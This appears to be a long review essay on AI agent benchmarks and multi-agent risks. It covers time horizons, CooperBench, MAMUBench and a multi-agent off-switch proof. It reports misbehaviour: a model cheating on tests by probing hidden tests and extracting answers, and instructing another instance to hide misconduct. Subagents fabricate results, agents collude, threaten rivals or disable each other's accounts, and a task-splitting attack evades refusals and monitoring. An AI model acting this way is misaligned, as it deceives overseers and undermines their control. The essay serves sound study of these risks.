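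This calculation relies on an old, imprecise measurement. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the estimate rose to 320 minutes on the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The curve's shape is also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 27-minute value falls in this flat region, so the b calculated from it is only a rough estimate.

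An agent with a 33% success rate on 16-hour tasks can have a better chance on some of them than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon of about two hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. For example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A time horizon therefore leaves out the work that is easiest to share among many agents. It also can't be multiplied by the number of agents, so ten agents with a two-hour horizon do not have a twenty-hour horizon.

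### Near the top of the scale

METR warns that its Time Horizon 1.1 suite does not give reliable values above 16 hours. The suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. If an agent passes most of the long tasks, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated in a February progress report.

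METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

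METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), but this removed all the data on several important long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

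Checks on earlier research benchmarks found less cheating. Chan and colleagues found no rule-breaking when they checked their agents' logs in 2024, and Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 attempts for using forbidden websites. These checks looked for different things, so the numbers alone don't show that agents now cheat more. METR points out that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

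Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure what an agent can do within the rules. But an agent that cheats then gets the same zero as one that couldn't do the task, and these are different problems. The 11.3-hour horizon doesn't show how much each problem lowered it. METR discussed the cheating separately, but a leaderboard with a single score wouldn't show it.

METR has since broadened its tests. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to assess (METR, 2026). Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows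 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### A research question without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness more directly. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a certain kind of model expects. The papers' original authors graded the results.

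Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing credit. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped with only one engineering problem, a fault in the harness. The researchers had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

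The original authors rejected both agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unusual data and, when they failed, argued that no such method could work, which one original author called "a huge leap".

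The agents also received plenty of criticism that they failed to use. Other AI models reviewed their drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

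Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results. They could delegate work to subagents, which invented or misreported results five times. The lead agent was instructed to check the subagents' work and caught the error each time. A grader that looked only at the finished papers would have missed both the errors and the checks.

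To find out whether the harness had caused these problems, the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent did find suitable real-world data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. Its paper had most of the same faults.

The evidence is still thin, partly because two papers are a small sample. The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the work. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing, and AI companies have since released stronger models. The study is good evidence that these agents had trouble with judgment when they had no score to guide them, but it is a weak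 basis for predicting how long the trouble will last.

### What the scores support

High scores on these benchmarks are good evidence that an agent can do research engineering when someone has defined the problem and chosen how to measure success. The agents in the Kirgis experiments also managed the engineering, which is consistent with this. An agent can win medals on MLE-bench without finding suitable data or a suitable measure, but Chan and colleagues note that both tasks are part of real AI research, which may also begin without a clear problem statement.

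Faster progress on benchmarks also doesn't translate directly into faster research. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

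OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on its own research work. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), by autumn 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training but only 29% when building environments for training and testing models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

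These rates look low beside time horizons of many hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. Part of the gap may arise because the two measures use different people's times. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take a maintainer about one to three hours. The ratio comes from a small set of tasks and may not hold at OpenAI, but it suggests that a long time horizon and a modest success rate on a few hours of expert work can both be correct.

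Neither kind of figure shows how research agents affect one another. METR reports that OpenAI's incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An agent working alone on a benchmark task has no other instance to instruct. OpenAI had found relevant incidents by monitoring the model's use inside the company.

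## Why good results alone do not guarantee a good group

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, each fix 95% of the bugs in a benchmark that never includes a file another agent is halfway through editing. When they find such a file in a shared codebase, A restores it to its last saved version and starts again, while B leaves a message and works on something else. Two copies of A may keep undoing each other's work, while two copies of B will probably finish, and this difference could not have been predicted from their identical solo scores.

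A solo score is an agent's average over a set of tasks in an environment that does not respond strategically. A compiler, for example, reports errors in the agent's code but does not adapt to the agent's behaviour. In a group, each agent's environment includes other agents, whose actions depend partly on its own. This puts agents in situations that the benchmark did not test, so their solo scores do not determine how the group will behave.

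The argument shows only that a group can do badly even when each agent does well alone. It doesn't show that such groups usually do badly, and the two copies of B do fine. Solo scores are still useful, since agents that can't fix a bug alone are unlikely to fix it together.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same argument about safety for organisations that control every agent they run, so the argument doesn't depend on hostile outsiders. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that a group may lack a property that all its members have, and may also have a dangerous ability that none of them has.

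### Ten agents that each fail 5% of the time

A solo score doesn't show whether agents tend to fail at the same time, which matters even if they never interact. Suppose ten agents each do one task per round and each fail in 5% of rounds. If their failures are independent, all ten succeed in about 60% of rounds (0.95^10) and at least one fails in the other 40% or so, but they almost never all fail together. If they instead share a model and instructions and make exactly the same errors, they all fail together in 5% of rounds and all succeed in the rest.

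| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each agent | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of failures per round | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rounds with at least one failure | about 40% | 5% |
| Rounds in which more than half fail | about 3 in a million | 5% |
| Rounds in which all ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Which group is better depends on the job. If the agents write ten parts of a program that fails when any part is wrong, the group with identical errors is better, because its program works in 95% of rounds instead of 60%. If they vote on whether a patch is safe, the group with independent errors is much better, because its majority is extremely rarely wrong.

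If each of the ten agents fails 5% of the time, and interacting doesn't change that rate, at least one will fail in between 5% and 50% of rounds. The rate is 5% if they always fail together and 50% if no two ever fail in the same round. Real groups probably fall somewhere in between. A tester could find out where by giving all ten agents the same tasks separately and counting how often their errors coincide, but an average score doesn't show this.

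There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Yang and colleagues note that shared models, prompts and sources of evidence can make agents behave alike, so their agreement may look like stronger evidence than it is. Anderson similarly worries that if something in a codebase read by thousands of agents leads one of them to misbehave, it may affect many others at the same time. He recommends monitoring the agents with a different model from the one they use, ideally from a different model family.

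### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

When agents can affect one another, how they can fail depends on what each is trying to achieve and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses these two factors to distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act in a way that achieves it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following the American rule, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian rule. Another model described traffic scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so each driver would have passed a test on its own country's rule. The researchers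 chose rules that clash, so the result does not show how often agents would fail in practice.

In a conflict, agents whose goals differ but are not completely opposed reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. An agent that has the lake to itself can leave fish for next year without the risk that another agent will take them.

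Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group don't want. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusted their prices automatically. Where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, according to research that Hammond and colleagues describe. These were not language-model agents, but the worry also applies to AI safety methods that use one model to check another, because the check fails if the two models cooperate to deceive the people relying on it.

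A general test of "cooperation" would therefore be hard to interpret, since quick agreement was the problem in Anthropic's pricing game.

### What contact adds to a failure

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction between agents can play in a security failure, which they call inherited, amplified, composition-induced and structurally multi-agent.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and an agent in a group obeys it. If the agent would have done the same alone, with the same consequences, the failure is inherited. Contact with other agents amplifies the failure if it makes the failure more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more damaging. For example, the agent might forward the instruction to ten others, or save it in a shared memory where it remains after the page is gone.

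A composition-induced failure appears only when agents or steps are combined. Yang and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful request into fragments, each of which looks harmless alone. Anderson describes a similar real-world case, in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Anthropic's Claude divide an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. This got around both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring, although people with harmful intentions had set up the arrangement.

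Structurally multi-agent failures involve properties that only a group can have. One agent can't collude or rig a vote by itself.

These distinctions affect how to test for a failure. For the first three roles, a tester can remove the contact and see whether the failure stays the same, becomes less serious or disappears. Many of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited lack this comparison. Removing the contact would also remove any collusion, so a tester looking for collusion has to keep the group and change something else, such as whether the agents have a private channel.

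### Agents that wait for permission only when alone

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, modify it or shut it down, even when its goals give it a reason to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that a group of corrigible agents is not always corrigible.

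The argument starts from the off-switch game, a model of one agent. The agent can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or block the action. The person knows what the action is worth, but the agent doesn't. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because a person who judges correctly will allow the good action and block the bad one. The agent therefore has a reason to wait.

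Real people make mistakes. In the model, a person approves an action worth u with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. The agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that waiting is at least as good as the other two options exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent stops waiting if it is too sure about the action or trusts the person too little. When σ and β are both 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

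In the simplest two-agent example, from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If the other system is off, waiting for permission is worth 5 and acting is worth 4, so each system alone would wait. If both are on, they get 6 each when both wait and 3 each when both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2.

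A system should wait if it expects the other to wait, since 6 is more than 4, and act if it expects the other to act, since 3 is more than 2. Both systems waiting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is both acting, because neither system can do better by changing its choice alone. The same two systems might wait or act, depending on what they expect of each other. The researchers call a group corrigible only if every agent is content to wait in every equilibrium, so this pair fails.

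In the published version's main example, the agents and the person overseeing them all receive the same payoff, so rivalry like that between the two countries does not explain the result. Two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's.

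When the second agent is off, the first expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. But if the second agent is going to launch, the first expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching, so it launches. Launching prevents the manager from running only the other campaign, which the first agent thinks will lose money. The second agent reasons similarly. The only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking, even though each expects a better result if both wait.

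Corrigibility carries over to the group if the joint value is exactly the sum of the separate values. The other agents' actions then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so its best choice is the same as when it is alone. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents. In other cases, whether an agent waits while the other acts depends on how much its own action would add. Suppose an agent values its own action at 0.4, and two actions are worth an extra 0.15 when taken together. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so it no longer waits.

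Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as "knife-edge". That is fair for the guarantee, but an agent well inside the limit has some margin. With an estimate of 0.2 instead of 0.4, it would see a contribution of 0.35 and still wait. The advertising agents were very close to the limit even when alone, preferring to wait by only 0.01. Their failure also depends on the manager's mistakes, because waiting could never leave either agent worse off if the manager always picked the best available option.

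The detailed analysis covers two agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate and don't learn from each other. Agrawal and colleagues say that taking turns or exchanging messages could make the problem better or worse. Their proof refutes the claim that corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, but it can't show whether language models reason this way or how often such a failure would occur in practice.

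### Are these just solo failures repeated?

A sceptic could accept this logic and still think it matters little. Lone agents already cheat on tests and misreport results, and a company running 1,000 agents with a 5% failure rate should expect about 50 failures per round even if the agents never interact. Reports of groups behaving badly may therefore reflect only the large number of agents being run.

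The objection is right about inherited failures, since a solo test can find the problem and the sensible remedy is to fix the agent. Anderson grants part of the objection even for the OpenAI agents that made contact in July 2026. Those agents were unlikely to find their message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have encouraged behavior that had already begun.

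But a tester can't assume that every failure in a group comes from a flaw the agents already had individually. Anderson cites research by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, agents disabled one another's user accounts, which a lone agent has no opportunity to do. The agents may well have already been willing to go too far to complete a task, but a solo bug-fixing test would not have shown what they would do to a rival.

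### Could a tester fake the other agents?

A better single-agent test might include scripted peers. The tester could put one agent in a sandbox with a fake message board where invented colleagues recommend reading the hidden test answers, then count how often the agent follows the advice. This would keep most of the advantages of testing one agent.

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, accepts that a solo test might in theory bring out the same behaviour, but replies that it can't show how a larger group would develop or what it would become able to do. He has a professional interest in this conclusion, since his organisation promotes research on multi-agent safety. Hammond, who led the 2025 report and co-wrote the corrigibility paper, works there too. Still, the reply can be checked with simple arithmetic.

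Suppose the scripted test shows that an agent copies a shortcut 10% of the time after a peer recommends it. With the same agent and the same solo result, the shortcut can die out or spread, depending on how many peers each user tells. If each user recommends it to five agents who have not heard of it, each recruits 0.5 new users on average, and the practice dies out after reaching about two agents in total. If each user recommends it to 20 such agents, each recruits two on average, and the number of new users doubles at each step until the agents run out of new peers to tell.

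A tester who knows how many peers each agent can reach could include this in a forecast. But the 10% figure may change. The twentieth recommendation may be more persuasive than the first, agents may improve the shortcut as they pass it on, or one of them may object and persuade the rest to stop. A script contains only the developments its writer thought of. Scripted peers are therefore good for finding a bad tendency, but a clean result is weaker evidence that a real group would be safe.

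Some evidence also suggests that the danger is limited for now. A 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, cited by Anderson, examined how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risks easy to mitigate. Anderson suggests that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. He may be right, but the study still counts against the idea that bad behaviour passes easily through any group of agents.

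### Will better models solve the problem?

Better models will probably fix some of the problems that arise in groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others. If agents have exactly the same goal and can talk, none of them has a reason to lie, so one can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it. Benchmarks such as CooperBench try to measure how far current coding agents are from coordinating this way.

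With conflict and collusion, however, more capable agents may produce worse outcomes. An agent that is better at predicting its rivals may also be better at threatening them, or may see sooner that they would all profit from higher prices. But Hammond and colleagues note that capable agents could also mediate disputes, find compromises that people had missed and check that everyone keeps to an agreement. It is therefore hard to predict whether greater ability will help overall.

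Training may matter at least as much as ability. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete to make money. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Encouragingly, this shows that a developer can correct such behaviour. But agents need some resistance to manipulation, and training them to go along with their peers could make collusion more likely. A higher solo score would not show whether a developer had found the right balance.

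### When a group is safer than its members

Contact between agents can also prevent failures. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, lead agents caught false results from their subagents. Yang and colleagues say that the same arrangement of agents can raise or lower risk, depending on the models, their roles and what needs protection.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that testing AI systems in isolation can make them look less useful for safety than they are. He discusses a laboratory-safety benchmark whose creators considered models unsafe to deploy because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Suppose a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%. If their errors are independent and the researcher acts on the assistant's warnings, adding the assistant cuts the share of missed hazards from 20% to 6% (0.2 × 0.3), even though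 the assistant looks inadequate alone.

This is a good objection to the idea that groups are inherently riskier, but it also supports the claim that solo scores don't determine how a group will perform. The 6% figure depends on the errors being independent, as does the first column of the table above. With the same individual rates of 80% and 70%, the share of hazards that get through could range from zero, if the assistant catches everything the researcher misses, to 20%, if it catches none of them.

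Radpour expects people and AI to make different errors because a language model doesn't get tired or become careless after months of routine. Two copies of the same model have no such obvious difference. Reid and colleagues also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of judging independently. If two reviewing agents each miss 30% of faults, together they would miss 9% if their errors are independent, but the full 30% if they always overlook the same faults.

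## What happens when agents share code or a budget

To measure what agents gain or lose by working together, a tester can give the same tasks to a group and to a single agent. The coordination gap is the single agent's success rate, called the solo baseline, minus the group's success rate. If the single agent completes 50% of the tasks and the group completes 30%, the gap is 20 percentage points. On some work a group does better than one agent, which makes the gap negative.

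### Two features in one codebase

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, measured this gap for pairs of coding agents. They chose 34 pull requests from 12 open-source libraries, none of which appears in SWE-bench. They built a set of up to 12 features around each pull request, all of which programmers might want to add to the same version of the code. Each pair of features in a set is one task, so a set of six gives 15 tasks. The benchmark has 652 tasks in all.

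In one task, both features affect how a library serialises images, or converts them into a form that a program can store or send. One agent has to make the process handle images that can change, and the other has to add a backup to the same process. A library can have both features. But if the first agent rewrote the conversion function while the second added a backup step that relied on the function's old output, each patch might work alone and the merged code would fail.

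Khatua and colleagues ensured that the features in each set were compatible by writing one solution that contained them all and passed every test. They also made the features overlap, and in 77.3% of the tasks the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files, so the coding should not be the main obstacle.

Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time but can't open its partner's files. When both have finished, the grader merges their patches and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. If an ordinary merge fails, the grader tries keeping both versions of the conflicting passage, then uses a small language model to resolve the conflict, so that differences in layout don't count as failures.

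Every model did worse in pairs than alone:

| Model | Tasks passed by one agent | Tasks passed by two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues round the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 25%, about half the solo baseline. Their abstract gives an average drop of 30%, which is smaller than any average calculated from these counts. Across all five models, pairs passed 46% fewer tasks than single agents, a fall of about 15 percentage points. On a second measure, which weights each difficulty level equally, the average drop was 41% and the weakest model's drop was 32%. The 30% therefore makes more sense as a rough minimum than as an average.

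The pairs were also at a disadvantage because neither member can try out the merged code, while a lone agent can run both features together before submitting. In an ordinary project, one programmer would often merge first and the other would then adapt. Some of the gap therefore comes from the separation the benchmark imposes, and two people who could only exchange messages might struggle too. The benchmark also gives no credit for speed, although two agents working at once might finish sooner.

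In a small trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature to the task, as the benchmark's design suggests, some decline was inevitable because more features had to work at once. If each feature independently had an 83% chance of passing, two would both pass 69% of the time, three would all pass 57% of the time, and four 47%. The actual results for three and four agents were lower, which suggests that adding agents also reduced success in some other way.

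### Why messages did not help

Pairs that could exchange messages were no more successful than pairs that couldn't, even though some agents used as much as a fifth of their steps to communicate. The messages did reduce conflicts between patches. When the grader used only the ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. When it also used its fallbacks, they passed 27.9% either way, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that the grader could repair.

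The grader could not repair a disagreement about what the code should do. In one failed task, two agents settled exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Their edits didn't overlap, but the result still failed the tests. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they emphasized preventing merge conflicts and dividing files by line number much more than agreeing on how the two features should behave together.

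When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of attempts had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because easier tasks are easier to plan. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more file names and line numbers.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why pairs failed. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly explained its work and its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In one case, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where the related code would go. The merge failed because the first agent had written its part as though the partner's code would never be added.

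Broken promises accounted for another 32%. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the work as done, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not have found this out in time. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, as when an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply.

Khatua and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training contributes to the problem. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be lying but unhelpful when an agent can't see its partner's files. Agents in successful pairs tended to be specific, for example by giving each other exact line ranges or a choice between two fully described plans.

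### Eighty agents and a fantasy game

Agents in Anthropic's game-building experiment shared a repository, so they could see and build on one another's merged work. Anthropic varied the group size from 10 to 80 agents. It also tried three sets of instructions, but the choice among them made little difference. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams, prescribed teams such as programmers and play testers for others, and made one agent the chief executive in the rest.

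As the groups of agents grew, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests. The share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview still merged most of theirs. Judging by who wrote each file, though, these higher merge rates overstate how much better the two newer models worked together.

Anthropic measured this with a score for code sharing. For each file an agent has worked on, the score takes the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another. Other agents wrote 10% and 80%, so its score is

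(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.23

An agent that never touches a shared file scores 0. One that mostly makes small changes to other agents' files scores close to 1.

With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the typical agent had written nearly all the code in its own files. Agents that stay out of each other's files seldom produce conflicting patches, so these agents merged more pull requests by hardly working together. Code sharing was low for every model, and Sonnet 5 was the only one that edited shared files comparatively often and still merged most of its pull requests.

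Keeping to separate files can be a sensible way to divide work. Programmers do it on purpose, and so did some of the successful pairs in CooperBench. It becomes a limitation when a job can't be divided by file. A change to how a calendar program stores dates, for instance, affects every part that reads a date.

None of the models produced a good game. Their games were hard to learn, had confusing interfaces and ran at speeds that didn't suit people. Anthropic blames this partly on the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination would not fix. The smallest group had 10 agents, so the experiment has no single-agent baseline, and one agent might have made an equally bad game for much less money.

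### One agent per user

The agents in both experiments were working on a common project. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user, and the users' wishes partly competed. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated environments, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Three of the environments, with 74 of the scenarios, make up the benchmark MAMUBench.

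The solo baseline is a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request. Paliskara and colleagues compared it with teams in which each user had a separate agent, and they tested the teams with and without messaging. The table shows results for two Claude models with messaging allowed. The rows use different measures, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Environment and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
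|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: value of merged pull requests, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator granted a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

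In the shared-budget environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each want an agent to run a list of jobs overnight. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that would need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Each agent learns how much a job matters only from its own user's account of deadlines and consequences. Someone has to decide which jobs to drop, but in the larger teams most agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6.

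Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. This improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users beat the coordinator, but the largest teams still did not. Part of this advantage may come from the extra instructions rather than the leader, since the coordinator had to infer priorities from the users' requests.

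The merge queue results support that explanation. Four users each want a pull request merged before a deadline, but there isn't enough testing capacity for all of them. Teams left to themselves merged two pull requests in order of value at most 49% of the time, while the coordinator did so at least 97% of the time. Teams reached 97% of the best possible value when a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the last pull request at the start. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priorities but no lead.

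### Missing facts and missed patients

The clinic environment distinguishes failures caused by missing information from failures to use available information. Urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is full, so an agent has to move a routine appointment and then rebook the displaced patient. In half of the scenarios, each urgent patient explains everything in one call. In the others, the facts are spread over two to five calls, which may come from different family members and reach different agents.

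A team of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded with 92.8% of patients when each patient told the whole story at once, close to the coordinator's 96.8%. When the facts were scattered, the team's success rate fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator's was still 92.6%. The agents seem to have had real trouble passing information to each other.

Opus 5's team trailed the coordinator by a similar margin in both conditions, so its problem was different. When its agents missed an urgent patient in the scattered scenarios, the agent handling the booking already had all the facts in 57% of cases. It often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving someone else's appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. An agent acting for one patient may be reluctant to disturb another, but this counted as a failure in the scenarios.

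Opus 5 teams did worse when they could send messages, succeeding 69.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% on the same episodes without messaging. Without messaging, the agents could still leave information in shared patient notes, which seems to have been a better way to pass it on.

Clear instructions fixed most of the problem. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to give urgent patients same-day appointments, to act on facts from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's score rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, and the Sonnet 5 team's from 65.3% to 91.8%. Both teams then scored higher than the coordinators, but this doesn't show that a team is better, because the coordinators had worked without these instructions. For Opus 5, three different sets of instructions worked almost equally well, and all three included the stricter booking rule. Much of its coordination gap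 therefore came from disagreement about whose appointment should come first.

### Orders placed before the messages arrive

In the environment for group meals and trips, one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the final order is checked against it. In 94% to 99% of completed team episodes, another agent had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47% to 67% of episodes had that agent received the message by the time it ordered. The harness delivered messages between turns, so an agent could check out before receiving them.

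Teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had arrived, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not. To test whether late delivery was the cause, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes, this time blocking agents from checking out until they had read all their messages. They also reran the same episodes unchanged, because a second attempt might succeed by luck.

The plain rerun fixed 45.5% of the failed Opus 5 episodes, and the block fixed 73.1%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 30.3% and 62.3%. Letting only a lead agent check out worked no better than the plain rerun, although leads had helped a lot with the shared budget. A lead can decide which jobs matter, but it can also place an order while messages are still unread.

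These remedies depend on someone controlling the whole arrangement. A company can add a rule to its own ordering system or appoint a lead agent for its researchers. This is harder when agents belonging to strangers meet on the same website. A coordinator may not be an option there, because all the users would have to trust the same agent with their requests.

### When a group does better

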